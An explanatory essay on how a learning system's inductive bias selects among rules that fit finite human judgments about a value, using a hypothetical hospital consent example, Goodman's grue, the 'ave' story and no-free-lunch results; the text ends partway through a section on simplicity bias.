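# How a learning system's inductive bias chooses among extensions of a human value

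## How finite judgments leave a value concept open

A value concept is a concept people use to judge what is good, right or wanted, such as consent, honesty or harm. People learn these concepts from a limited number of examples and corrections, then apply them to situations that the examples didn't cover. They mostly agree about the new situations, but sometimes they discover that they had been using one word for two or three different rules, which had led to the same judgment in every earlier case.

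AI developers now also use examples to teach value concepts to machines. According to *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), a company sets out the values it wants in a document, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution, and trains a language model on behavior that accords with it. Many of the examples are preference pairs, which consist of two responses to one prompt and a label showing which is better. Liu and colleagues used 4,000 pairs for each of 49 values and measured how training on one value shifted a model's adherence to others. The similarity between two values' written descriptions barely predicted the shift (a rank correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be perfect agreement), so reading a value's description is not enough to know what a model trained on examples of it will do elsewhere.

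### Fitting the examples

A labeled example pairs a case with a verdict, such as the record of an operation with the label "the patient consented" or "the patient did not consent". A rule fits the examples if it gives every case the right label. Real networks usually fit only approximately, but the exact definition is enough here. A very large set of adjustable numbers determines a neural network's rule, and training changes those numbers step by step until the network's outputs match the labels.

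AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, gives an example of what can then go wrong. Someone wants to predict how energetic they will feel, so they log their energy at scattered times over a couple of days. They join the points with straight lines and extend the outermost lines past the first and last entries. The predictions between entries are decent, and more entries would improve them. After the last entry, the line falls forever, although real energy rises and falls. More data would not fix this, because the method always continues in a straight line. That tendency is the method's inductive bias. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learning process arrive at one rule rather than another when both fit the data. Neural networks also have an inductive bias, often toward simple functions, but it is harder to identify than the use of straight lines.

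Developers test a trained system on labeled examples held back from training. Under certain conditions, statistical learning theory can guarantee that a rule that did well in training will also do well on these examples. *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning* notes that the guarantee does not hold when the test cases come from a different distribution than the training cases. Two rules can also pass the same test but disagree about all the cases it did not include.

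Machine learning researchers call this underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many predictors with similar error rates. This becomes a problem when those predictors behave differently on unfamiliar data. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) includes that disagreement in its definition and counts the ways of fitting the data that lead to different predictions outside it. Philosophers of science have long called the same problem in scientific theories underdetermination. Here, underdetermination means that the data fit several rules that disagree about further cases.

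In a fable told in the field, someone trains a classifier to detect tanks hidden in a forest. It does very well, but it turns out that all the tank photographs were taken in one kind of weather and all the empty-forest photographs in another, and the classifier has learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. The tanks are in sunshine in Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* and under cloud in *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015), but in both versions "tank" and "weather" fit every label. *Identifying ambiguous inductions* adds that a person looking at the photographs might have noticed both possibilities and asked which one the trainer meant, or produced a new picture to tell them apart. A photograph of a tank in the other weather would be a separating case, meaning a case on which two rules that agree on the training data give different verdicts.

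### What a value extension is

Logicians use "extension" for the set of things a concept applies to, so in their sense a concept has one extension. The extension of "dog", for example, is every dog, past, present and future.

A value extension is a rule that applies a value concept to every case and agrees with the judgments already given. "Extension" here has its everyday sense of carrying something further, as when a town extends a road. A value concept can have a great many value extensions because there are many ways to extend a finite set of judgments. Each value extension picks out its own set of cases, which is its extension in the logician's sense. Two formulas that give the same verdict on every possible case count here as one rule.

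The judgments a learner receives do not show which extension of a value concept, if any, is correct. This is compatible with "consent" having exactly one correct extension, fixed by what the word means or by moral fact.

Liu and colleagues already use a similar notion in experiments. They treat a value as a function that takes a scenario and two possible actions and returns one of the actions. Such a function returns an action for every scenario, including those that no rater has seen.

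### The size of the gap

Suppose that ten yes/no features, such as whether the patient spoke and whether the doctor had explained the risks, describe every case completely. There are then 2^10 = 1,024 possible cases. A rule assigns yes or no to each case, so there are 2^1,024 possible rules.

If people label 100 of the 1,024 cases, a rule that fits their judgments must give the labeled verdict on those 100 but can give either verdict on the other 924. That leaves 2^924 complete rules, roughly 10^278, that agree with every judgment made. Labeling 1,000 cases still leaves 2^24 rules, nearly 17 million, and only labeling all 1,024 reduces the number to one.

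*Limitations*, a section of an artificial intelligence textbook, gives the general form of this calculation and concludes that nobody can learn from data alone. If every function were equally likely to be the true one, no prediction method would do better than any other on the unlabeled cases. Learning succeeds because some functions are more likely than others, and a learner needs a bias that favors the more likely ones.

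Nearly all of the 10^278 rules assign verdicts to the unlabeled cases as if at random. No one would propose such a rule, and a sensible learner will never end up with one. But all of these rules fit the labels, so something other than the labels has to exclude them.

Ten features is also a very small number. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, describes a task in which each image shows the same digit twice, one above the other, and the label names the digit. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower one, but each curve of each digit also predicts the label, so the images hold hundreds of usable features. Showing which distinctions are worth drawing takes further data in which some of these features no longer occur together.

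### Three rules for consent

The difficulty that matters for values is choosing among the few rules that a reasonable person might hold. The following example is hypothetical.

A hospital's staff label past cases to train a network to judge whether a patient consented to a treatment. In every case they label as consent, the patient said yes, knew the relevant facts, and would approve of the treatment on reflection. In every case they label as no consent, all three conditions are false. The staff therefore never had to decide which of the three they were using to judge consent.

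At least three extensions of the concept of consent fit the judgments. In the first, a patient consents if they said yes; in the second, if they said yes and were informed; and in the third, if they would approve on reflection, whatever they said at the time. Suppose two new patients arrive. One said yes because the surgeon misdescribed the operation, and would object on learning the truth. The other arrived unconscious after an accident and said nothing, but would approve of the operation on reflection.

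| Case | Said yes | Said yes and was informed | Would approve on reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases labeled consent | consent | consent | consent |
| Past cases labeled no consent | no consent | no consent | no consent |
| Misled patient | consent | no consent | no consent |
| Unconscious patient | no consent | no consent | consent |

The case of the misled patient separates the "said yes" rule from the other two, but it takes the case of the unconscious patient to separate those two from each other. Both disagreements are about what consent is, not just about borderline cases. An unconscious patient has not consented if consent is something a patient does. But if consent consists in the patient's considered wishes, speech is only evidence of it, and a silent patient may have consented as fully as anyone.

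Labeling the two new cases and training again fixes those two, but it may not work in general, because the cases missing from a data set tend to be ones its makers did not imagine. Soares illustrates the problem with a training set that rates happy human beings highly and pointless suffering poorly. The simplest generalization may be that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are valuable, and cheap mechanical imitations of happy people would satisfy it. A label on one imitation would exclude that rule, but it is entirely plausible that nobody would think to include one, because the right verdict is so obvious.

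Real models show the same pattern. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, fine-tuned language models on chat transcripts that expressed preferences among cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences were consistent with a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or no wider value at all. Before fine-tuning on the same cheese data, one model had trained on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and another on documents that explained them by attachment to America. Afterwards the first model favored cheaper items in art, transportation and fashion, while the second leaned toward pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Li and colleagues call this a toy demonstration, and people wrote the documents that produced the difference. Still, it shows that the same data can lead to different values depending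 on what a model learned beforehand.

### When the valued thing turns out not to exist

In the hospital, the new cases are unusual, but everyone still knows what patients and operations are. A discovery about the world can leave a value concept more open.

Someone might honor the "vital spirit", a force once thought to distinguish living things from dead matter. They see it in every person they meet but not in corpses or stones, and they think it gravely wrong to destroy it. Then they learn that no such force exists. Their past judgments fit "honor living bodies" and "honor minds" equally well, because every living body they judged had a mind, and everything else they judged had neither a living body nor a mind. The two rules disagree about a body that still breathes after its mind has gone for good, and about a mind without a living body, if there can be one.

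Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* argues that when something a person values turns out to consist of something unexpected, the person should by default go on valuing it under the new description. Someone who values warmth and learns that heat is the disordered motion of particles should still value warmth. This is good advice when the old concept clearly corresponds to one thing in the new description. Soares gives an example in which a system trained to produce diamond counts carbon atoms, then adopts a physics in which atoms are not basic objects. People can see at once that nuclei with six protons are the carbon the system was counting, but building a system that can work this out remains an open problem.

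The vital spirit has two possible replacements, and the default does not determine which to use. Arbital discusses a similar case, in which a person who believed that goodness is whatever God wants stops believing in God. The person might give up on goodness, look for the nearest substitute for God, or start again from the moral feelings that came before the theory. Each response is stable once adopted, so requiring consistency cannot settle which one to adopt. The LessWrong essay *Ontological Crisis in Humans* concludes that when values rest on a mistaken picture of the world, we have little idea how to translate them into a corrected one.

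Armstrong places all of these cases on one scale, which runs from whether a car is still a car after a new coat of paint to a change in what the world is made of at the most basic level. Temperature falls somewhere in between. In the AXRP interview, the concept has two direct successors, the physicist's quantity and the feeling of hot and cold.

### The argument in four premises

The argument that a learning system makes an unacknowledged choice about values runs as follows.

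1. Many value extensions fit any finite set of judgments about a value concept, and some of them disagree about cases that matter.
2. The learner's inductive bias determines which of them the trained system applies.
3. Nothing in simplicity guarantees that this is the extension people intended.
4. The selection settles a question of value, and no person decided it.

Premise 1 would be false if the judgments and the learner's other information together ruled out all but one extension, or all but extensions that differ only on cases no one will ever meet. The counting example does not exclude this possibility, because it covers only labels. A language model is also trained on a great deal of human writing about deception and emergency surgery. An opponent of the premise would have to show that this writing narrows the extensions that far, rather than just adding more past cases of the kind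 that Nelson Goodman's "grue" puzzle shows to be insufficient.

Premise 2 is close to true by definition for any system that settles on a rule, because inductive bias is defined so broadly here. Refuting it would require showing that trained networks do not settle on one. A network might classify the misled patient's case as consent under one wording but not under another, or it might keep several extensions and refer cases to a person when they conflict. Evidence that the random starting point of training decides the outcome would also weaken the premise, because the outcome would then depend on chance rather than on the steady tendency the argument relies on.

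To refute premise 3, someone would need a proof, or at least a well-supported law, that the simplest rule fitting people's judgments about a value is the rule they meant. Showing that the simplest rule has usually been the intended one would not refute the premise, which denies only a guarantee, but a strong enough record could mean the premise isn't worth worrying about even if it is true.

Premise 4 says that the selection settles a question of value and that no person decided it, so it fails if either claim is false. The first might be false if choosing a learning method were purely a matter of predicting well. Sterkenburg's *Values in Machine Learning*, a draft of December 2025, examines the philosopher Johnson's argument that underdetermination by itself makes learning algorithms value-laden. Sterkenburg finds parts of the argument hasty, because engineers often have reasons for their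 designs that concern only getting the right answer, but still concludes that other value judgments inevitably enter in practice. The second claim is false if a person did decide, and Sterkenburg attributes the values in an algorithm to the choices of the engineers who design it. If an engineer foresaw the unconscious patient and picked a training method with that patient in mind, then a person chose the extension, even if nobody told the hospital.

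## Goodman's grue: why past cases do not single out a rule

Nearly all of the 10^278 rules in the ten-feature example look like noise, but premise 1 matters even for a learner that ignores them. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman (1906–1998) showed that the past cases would still not single out one rule. He needed only one rival rule, which is short enough to state in a sentence and does not look random.

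David Hume asked what justifies expecting unobserved cases to resemble observed ones. Goodman thought that nobody could supply the kind of justification people wanted, for induction or even for deduction, and asked instead which generalizations past cases support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) uses two examples to show that past cases don't support every generalization. A piece of copper that conducts electricity is evidence that all copper does, but a man in a room who is a third son is no evidence that all the men in the room are. The two inferences have the same grammatical form, so something other than form must make the copper inference good.

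### Grue and bleen

Take some future time t, such as the start of 2036. Goodman defines two new color words:

- An object is *grue* if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue.
- An object is *bleen* if someone examines it before t and it is blue, or if nobody examines it before t and it is green.

An object does not have to change color to be grue. An emerald that a jeweler examined in 2020 is grue because it is green, while one that stays in the ground until 2040 is grue only if it is blue.

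Suppose a gemologist examined a thousand emeralds before t and wrote "green" beside each one. The gemologist could just as truthfully have written "grue" each time. If generalizations get their support from their instances, "all emeralds are grue" has exactly as much support as "all emeralds are green". Examining another million emeralds before t would add equally to both. But the two generalizations conflict over every emerald first examined after t, so each of those emeralds is a separating case. Other choices of date and color produce endless further rivals. The course notes *Goodman's new riddle of induction* conclude that instances do not confirm every generalization they fall under.

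### Which word is the complicated one?

The obvious objection is that "grue" is a trick, because its definition, unlike that of "green", mentions a date. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap made a similar objection, suggesting that learners may generalize with purely qualitative words but not with words that refer to particular times or places.

Goodman answered that whether a word refers to a time depends on which words a language starts with. People could, for example, grow up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic color words. The table shows how their words correspond to the English ones.

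| Object | In English | In the other language |
|---|---|---|
| Green, examined before t | green | grue |
| Blue, examined before t | blue | bleen |
| Green, not examined before t | green | bleen |
| Blue, not examined before t | blue | grue |

To explain the English word "green", these people would have to say that a thing is green if it is grue and someone examines it before t, or if it is bleen and nobody does. Their definition of "green" mentions a date, just as the English definition of "grue" does. The definitions in the two languages have the same form with the color words swapped, so no test that looks only at form will favor "green" in both.

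The same goes for length. Measured in English, "all emeralds are green" is the shorter rule. The other language has a one-word predicate for grue and needs a long clause for green, so there the ranking is reversed. A learner that prefers the simpler rule therefore needs a language in which to measure simplicity, and the emeralds do not supply one. (The mathematical theory of description length has the same dependence, which appears there as a constant that varies with the programming language.)

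The philosopher Richard Swinburne pointed out a difference between "green" and "grue" that remains whichever word is defined in terms of the other. People can tell that an emerald is green by looking at it, but to tell whether it is grue they also need to know when someone first examined it. This gives people a good reason to prefer "green". But the reason comes from human eyesight and not from the thousand emeralds, so it is consistent with premise 1, which is only that the past judgments are not enough by themselves to determine a rule.

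### A grue-like rule for consent

A rule of this kind is easy to build for the hospital. Say that a patient *gronsents* to an operation if the staff label the case before 2036 and the patient says yes, or if they do not label it before then and the patient does not say yes. Gronsent fits every label the staff have given. A network that learned this rule would pass every test the staff could set before 2036 and would then approve operations on people who refuse them.

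Nobody would propose gronsent as an account of consent, because the date on which a hospital labels a case has no bearing on whether the patient agreed. That reason is itself a judgment about consent, although an easy one. Dates do matter in some settings, such as when a legislature raises the age of consent and the same words from the same person can count as consent one day but not the next.

The three extensions in the hospital example ("said yes", "said yes and was informed" and "would approve on reflection") are harder to deal with, because none mentions a date and each has defenders who could give reasons for it.

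Goodman's reversal also works on the rules "said yes" and "said yes and was informed". In everyday English, the first is shorter, and the second adds a condition to it. But suppose the hospital's forms have two basic terms: "authorized", for a patient who said yes knowing the relevant facts, and "acquiesced", for a patient who said yes without knowing them. On the forms, the informed rule is the single word "authorized", and the "said yes" rule becomes "authorized or acquiesced". Nobody keeps records in terms of grue and bleen, but real hospitals could easily use either of these vocabularies.

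Swinburne's test gives little help here. It is easier to check whether a patient said yes than to work out what they would approve of on reflection, so the test favors the "said yes" rule. That ease is a reason to use the rule on a busy ward, but it doesn't give us any reason to think that the misled patient consented.

### Three ways to rule out grue

Goodman's own solution relies on the history of language. A word is entrenched to the extent that people have used it, or other words for the same things, to make predictions. "Green" has a long history of such use, while "grue" has almost none. When two hypotheses have equally good records but conflict, the one with the better-entrenched word overrides the other. A hypothesis is projectible, meaning that people may rely on it for new cases, if it has positive instances, no counterexamples and some cases still to check, and if better-entrenched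 hypotheses override all its rivals.

Entrenchment rules out gronsent immediately. It also gives an opponent of premise 1 an argument. Human writing supplies more past cases, but it also shows which words people rely on when they go beyond those cases, and a language model could learn this. However, people have said "she agreed", "she knew what she was agreeing to" and "she would have wanted it" for a very long time. Goodman calls a hypothesis "nonprojectible" when it conflicts with another and neither overrides the other. The three rules for consent seem to be nonprojectible, and if they are, entrenchment does not choose between them.

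Even if one of the rules had a clearly longer history, following it could be worse than having no answer. In a country where doctors had always collected signatures and explained very little, "said yes" would be the most entrenched rule, and the misled patient would count as having consented. Moral improvement often happens when people abandon an entrenched rule for a less entrenched one, as reformers who objected to this practice would be asking them to do.

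*Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory*, an article published online by Cambridge University Press in 2022, argues that entrenchment does not solve the original puzzle. The theory describes how people choose their words and does not try to show that the choice will lead to true predictions. Goodman was content with this. Goodman (1984) held that a way of sorting things is neither true nor false, but that an induction using the wrong categories is invalid even if its conclusion happens to be true. Applied to consent, this would mean choosing between the three rules by whether their categories are right, which is different from whether they are true.

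W. V. O. Quine proposed a biological answer in a 1969 essay on natural kinds, arguing that humans and other animals are born with a sense of which things are alike. An animal that has learned to respond to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. People find two green emeralds more alike than a green one and a blue one, even if the last two are both grue. Natural selection could explain why this sense is useful, since animals that grouped things badly would have made worse predictions and left fewer descendants.

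If Quine is right, people may agree about new cases of consent because they share a sense of which situations are alike. But his evolutionary explanation for that shared sense does not fit consent well. An ancestor who misjudged which berries were poisonous might have died, whereas it is hard to see what penalty there was for misjudging whether an unconscious person had consented to surgery. Quine also thought that science often has to overrule our innate sense of similarity, which gives too much weight to color. Moral argument may have to overrule it too.

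Similarity has another weakness, which Goodman noticed in Carnap's early work. Carnap had proposed a way to recover colors using only information about which experiences are partly alike, by collecting the largest groups in which every member is partly like every other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates Goodman's objection with six colored bars, where every bar with green on it also has some black. Carnap's method finds the black group and the red group but no green group, because the green bars are all inside the black one. Goodman called this the "constant companionship" difficulty. The hospital's records are an extreme case, because saying yes, being informed and approving on reflection always occur together in them. Similarities among the past patients therefore cannot show which of the three the staff care about.

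Natural kinds may be more promising than felt similarity, because they are groupings that reflect the structure of the world, such as gold or water. The philosopher Richard Boyd argued that many natural kinds are clusters of properties that some mechanism keeps together. Consent fits this description rather well, because people who know the facts mostly say yes to things they would approve of on reflection. In the cases of the misled patient and the unconscious patient, deception or injury has broken the mechanism. The theory explains why the three conditions usually occur together, but Boyd expected kinds to have vague boundaries, so it does not settle which condition matters when only some are met.

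David Lewis's more ambitious answer is that some properties are objectively more natural than others, whatever language people speak. On his view, when several properties fit the way people use a word, the word refers to the most natural of them, so "green" means green and not grue. This would also settle which language to measure simplicity in, namely the one whose basic words name the most natural properties.

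Lewis's clearest examples of perfectly natural properties come from fundamental physics, and other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in those terms. A full physical definition of "said yes" would be very long, but one of "would approve on reflection" would probably be even longer. If so, naturalness favors the "said yes" rule for a reason that has no bearing on what doctors owe their patients. A defender of Lewis could suppose that morality has natural properties too, but would then have to explain how anyone could identify them.

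### The islanders and the airplane

In 1982 the philosopher Mark Wilson described people who didn't realize that one of their words was open in this way. Jackman (1999), in *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards*, retells the story with an islander called Edwin, who belongs to a people called the Druids. On their island all the birds fly and nothing else does. The Druids have a word, "ave", and believe that only aves can fly and that all aves are living things. Nothing they have said or done shows whether "ave" means "bird" or "flying thing".

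Edwin sees an airplane in the sky and calls it an ave without hesitation. When he later sees one land, he realizes that not all aves are alive. Suppose instead that the first airplane he sees is parked on the ground. It obviously isn't alive, so he says that it isn't an ave, and when he sees it take off he realizes that some things fly without being aves. In both cases Edwin thinks, and the other Druids agree, that he is using the word as he always has and that one of his old beliefs about aves was wrong.

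The order matters because Edwin classifies airplanes before he finds out that his beliefs conflict. He keeps the classification and gives up whichever belief contradicts it.

Jackman also gives a real example. Around 1820, naturalists gave the name "Grant's zebra" to a type of zebra found in Kenya, and a few years later they named a different-looking type from present-day Zimbabwe "Chapman's zebra". They later found that the two interbreed near the Zambezi river and shade into each other. Jackman argues that if they had explored the Zambezi before going deep into Zimbabwe, they would probably have concluded that Grant's zebra lives across most of East Africa, and the name would now cover the entire species. The Kenyan zebras have striped feet and the Zimbabwean ones do not, so the truth of "Grant's zebra has striped feet" depended on the explorers' route.

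Wilson thought such cases were very common in science. *Mark Wilson, Wandering Significance* (Milkov 2010), a review of a later book by Wilson, quotes his claim that much of a language's potential usage is "currently formless". Wilson meant that nobody has yet settled how to use its words in areas people rarely visit.

Something similar could happen in the hospital, where the form has only two boxes. Suppose the first silent patient is the unconscious accident victim. The surgeon ticks "consent" because the patient would obviously want the operation, and the staff come to treat consent as a matter of what patients would want. Suppose instead that the first silent patient is under anesthetic for a minor procedure, and the surgeon carries out a second one, rightly confident that the patient would approve. The patient wakes up glad of the result but furious that nobody asked, so the staff tick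 "no consent". When the accident victim arrives, they tick "no consent" again and justify the operation as an emergency. The order in which the patients arrive decides between the rules, as the inductive bias does in premise 2.

Philosophers disagree about what "ave" meant before the airplane came. Wilson, using an idea from the philosopher Hartry Field, suggested that it partly referred to birds and partly to flying things. A sentence is then true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither. "Some aves are tasty" is true, but "all aves lay eggs" is neither true nor false, because birds lay eggs and airplanes do not.

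Jackman argues that later use can help determine what a word meant all along. If Edwin first sees an airplane in flight, then "ave" always meant "flying thing", although nothing before then had settled this. In a later paper, *Temporal externalism, conceptual continuity, meaning, and use*, Jackman argues that anyone who attributes such definite meanings to past speakers must either accept that future use helps determine meaning or give up the idea that use gives words their meaning. Jackman's theory offers another explanation of the cases that Lewis explained by naturalness. An ancient Mesopotamian word could have referred to gold because later speakers developed it in that direction, rather than because gold is an especially natural property.

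A later development counts only if it preserves enough of people's firmly held beliefs and applications, and no rival development preserves significantly more. "Girl" once applied to boys as well, but the word has since changed its meaning, and the people who called boys girls were not making a mistake. Gronsent would fail this test, since it reverses nearly everything people believe about refusing. The three ordinary rules for consent might all pass it.

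If Jackman is right, a widely used AI system could help to make its own verdicts correct. Jackman imagines a neighbor who relies on Edwin's understanding of "ave" and dies before any airplane arrives, and argues that Edwin's later use can still determine what the neighbor meant. If hospital staff came to rely on a network in the same way, its verdicts might help to determine what "consent" had meant in the staff's earlier records. This goes beyond what Jackman claims, since the theory is about human speakers. It also would not apply to staff who still argued with the network, because they would not be relying on it as the neighbor relies on Edwin.

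### Who judges the next case

If a miner digs up a green emerald after t, then "all emeralds are grue" is false, and the emerald's color does not depend on what anyone decides. Consent is different, because the hospital could know everything about the unconscious patient, including that they would approve of the operation, and still not know whether they consented. The three rules give different answers about whether the same facts amount to consent, so someone has to judge.

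If the network only has to predict what the staff would say, its predictions about consent can be tested just as predictions about emeralds can, because the staff's answers are observable. This works well when the staff would give the same answer however the case came to them, but less well when they are in Edwin's position. Before the airplane arrives, Edwin would say one thing about it if he first saw it flying and another if he first saw it parked. What the staff would say about the unconscious patient may similarly depend on which patients they have seen before, who has talked to them, and how long they have had to think. Anyone predicting "the staff's verdict" must first decide which of these conditions to use, and that decision may already favor one of the three rules.

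Mistakes about consent are also easier to miss. Anyone who looks at an emerald can see its color, but a wrong verdict about consent may leave no trace unless the patient or someone else objects. A system could apply the "said yes" rule for years without anyone noticing its mistakes if the misled patients never found out.

### Is there one correct extension?

Some philosophers would say that there is a correct answer about the unconscious patient, whether or not anyone knows it. Moral facts might determine it, or the word "consent" might already refer to one definite thing, as "water" referred to H2O before anyone knew any chemistry. This view fits how people argue: they give reasons for their verdicts, and those who change their minds about the misled patient usually say that they used to be wrong, not that they have adopted a new rule. But Edwin says the same in both versions of the story,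 so feeling that you have discovered what a word meant all along is weak evidence that it already had a definite meaning.

On this view, premise 1 is only about the limits of the evidence. Premise 3 is substantive, because a network may find the right extension or miss it. Premise 4 needs more careful wording, because a network that picks a rule has not settled what consent is. It has given an answer that no person chose and that may be wrong. The correct extension might also differ from the one people intended, in which case a network could match their intentions perfectly and still be mistaken about consent.

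Other philosophers would say that the correct extension is partly indeterminate. A patient who meets all three conditions has consented, and a patient who meets none has not, but there may be no fact about whether some of the patients in between have consented. The misled patient may not be one of these. Most people will probably give up the "said yes" rule once they think about a surgeon who lies, which leaves only two rules. The unconscious patient is a better example of indeterminacy, because people can agree on all the facts of the case and still disagree indefinitely about whether the patient consented.

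The surgeon must decide whether to operate even if there is no fact about whether the unconscious patient consented. That decision can still have a clear answer, since saving a life can be right without consent. But the same difficulty returns if the hospital trains a network to judge which operations are permissible, because "permissible" is also a value concept and its past cases also fit several rules.

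Indeterminacy strengthens premise 1, because in some cases even complete knowledge of the facts would not select one rule. Premise 3 becomes trivial in those cases, since people intended no single extension that the simplest rule could match. Indeterminacy also affects premise 4. If there is no fact about whether the unconscious patient consented, a network that answers "consent" has picked one of several acceptable answers rather than discovered the right one. The choice can still matter even though no acceptable answer is wrong, because people often care who makes it. For example, there may be several fair ways to divide an estate, but the heirs would still be upset to learn that a clerk had picked one because it was easier to fit on the form.

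## Inductive bias: how a network settles on one rule

Even if several answers about the unconscious patient are acceptable, a trained network will usually give just one of them. According to Premise 2, that answer comes from the network's inductive bias. Better engineering could change the bias but not remove it, because a learner without a bias learns nothing about new cases.

### Why every learner needs a bias

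In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell described a learner with no preference among rules. It keeps every rule that fits its labels and takes a vote among them on each new case, but the vote always ties.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove by counting that the rules fitting a set of labels are split equally among the possible verdicts on any unlabeled case. In the ten-feature example, 100 labels leave 924 of the 1,024 possible cases unlabeled, so 2^924 rules fit. Fixing the verdict on one unlabeled case leaves 923 free, so 2^923 of those rules give "consent" for that case and 2^923 give "no consent". In general, with n possible cases, k possible verdicts and m labeled cases, k^(n−m) rules fit, and exactly k^(n−m−1) of them give each verdict on an unlabeled case.

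Results of this kind are called no-free-lunch theorems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate them with someone who predicts each morning whether their oatmeal will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories. Any method the person uses makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. So expecting tomorrow to resemble today does no better across the eight histories than expecting the opposite.

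David Wolpert, who published the best-known versions of the theorem in the 1990s, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject this conclusion because an average that gives every history equal weight assumes a world in which the past carries no information about the future. Naturally, all methods do equally badly there. Their weaker claim, which needs no average, is that in most standard learning problems, any method that goes straight from data to conclusions will do badly in some situation where another method would do well.

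*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short version of an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam that shows how to construct such a situation. For any computer program that predicts the next digit in a sequence of zeros and ones, we can build a sequence by running the program at each step and writing down whichever digit it rates as less likely. The program will never learn to predict this sequence, but another program could predict it perfectly because the sequence follows a fixed recipe.

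Ebtekar and colleagues argue that choosing a bias from experience, by noticing which biases worked on earlier problems, is another learning problem, to which the same count applies. They imagine a population of creatures, each born with a fixed way of responding to 19 possible inputs. Every day one input arrives, and the creatures that respond wrongly die. If every possible way of responding was equally common at the start, the survivors of the first three days do no better than chance on the fourth. Natural selection can produce good learners only if the starting population already favors some ways of responding over others.

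Networks still learn well in practice. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the theorems depend on labels without structure, whereas the problems people care about share much structure that suits neural networks. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) gives a formula that allows for this, in which a learner's performance depends on how well two lists of numbers align. Each list has one entry for every function that might be true. The first list describes the learner, and the second describes how likely each function is to be true. Engineers training a network to recognize tanks can check whether the lists align by testing it on more photographs. For consent, someone would have to fill in the second list by deciding how likely each extension is to be right, and people disagree about that.

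### Restricting the rules and preferring some of them

Mitchell's 1997 textbook distinguishes two kinds of bias. A restriction bias removes some rules from consideration. If the hospital allowed only rules that use a single box on the form, its system could never learn "said yes and was informed", however many examples it was trained on. A preference bias keeps all the rules available but ranks them, so the learner picks a low-ranked rule only if the higher-ranked ones fit worse.

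Restricting the rules a learner can consider can make it settle on one without making that rule right. Ebtekar and colleagues give an example using the whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps around at 19 like the hours on a clock. An unknown function returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. The obvious function, f(x) = x, fits all three points and returns 0 for 0. The function x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) also fits them, but returns 9 for 0. A learner that allows only straight lines has 361 functions to choose from, and only f(x) = x fits. A learner that allows only functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b also has 361 to choose from, and only the function that returns 9 fits. The second family looks contrived, but the three data points give no reason to prefer the first.

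Neural networks put few limits on the rules they can represent. In a well-known 2017 experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in a standard image collection with random ones. Ordinary networks still learned to fit the labels almost perfectly, although they did badly on new images. The same networks did well on new images when trained on the true labels. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) discusses what this implies. A network that can fit random labels could also represent a huge number of absurd rules that agree with the true labels on the training images, so its good results on new images must come from a preference among the rules that fit. A large network trained on the hospital's records could represent all three rules for consent and gronsent.

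People usually know about restrictions because someone has to write them down. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard methods take both the data and a set of candidate rules as inputs, so anyone can question the bias. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn call the bias of deep networks implicit because nobody designed the algorithm to have it. This difference bears on premise 4. A statistician who limits a model of consent to one box on the form makes a choice that colleagues can see and object to, while an engineer who trains a large network also chooses a bias but probably couldn't say what it is.

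### Where a network's preference comes from

A network's architecture is the arrangement of its units and the formula each unit applies to its input. Its optimizer is the procedure that adjusts its parameters, usually a version of stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly changes them slightly in the direction that reduces the error on a few examples. Both can contribute to the network's inductive bias.

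The optimizer's contribution is easiest to see in linear regression, where a model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. When there are more features than examples, many sets of weights fit the examples perfectly. Gradient descent that starts from zero finds the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

Suppose the hospital uses such a model with three features: whether the patient said yes, whether they knew the relevant facts, and whether they would approve on reflection. Each feature is +1 if the condition holds and −1 if it does not, and a positive total means consent. The features agree in every past case, so any three weights that add up to 1 fit the records perfectly. Weights of 1, 0 and 0 give the "said yes" rule, while 0, 0 and 1 give "would approve on reflection". Gradient descent raises all three weights together and stops at one third each, so the model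 decides by majority, a rule no one at the hospital had proposed. It classifies the cases of the misled patient and the unconscious one as lacking consent, since each meets at most one condition. But it classifies a case as consent when the patient said yes without knowing the facts and would have approved anyway, which the rule "said yes and was informed" excludes.

In deeper networks, much of the preference seems to come from the architecture. Every setting of a network's parameters makes it compute some function, and many settings can produce the same function. Researchers call this correspondence the parameter-to-function map. To measure it, they draw parameters at random, as engineers do before training, and record which function the untrained network computes. P(f) is the probability that this function is f.

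In 2018 Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues found that these probabilities are extremely unequal. For functions of yes/no features, they follow a bound of the form

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K(f) is an estimate of the function's description length, and a and b do not depend on f. The longer a function's description, the less likely a random network is to compute it, and the limit on its probability falls exponentially.

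Suppose someone writes a program by tossing a coin for each bit, in a language where every program marks its own end. A particular 10-bit program has a 1 in 2^10 chance of coming up, whatever the later tosses would have been, while a particular 30-bit program has a 1 in 2^30 chance. Similarly, a function that needs only a few of a network's parameters leaves the others free to vary, so many parameter settings produce it.

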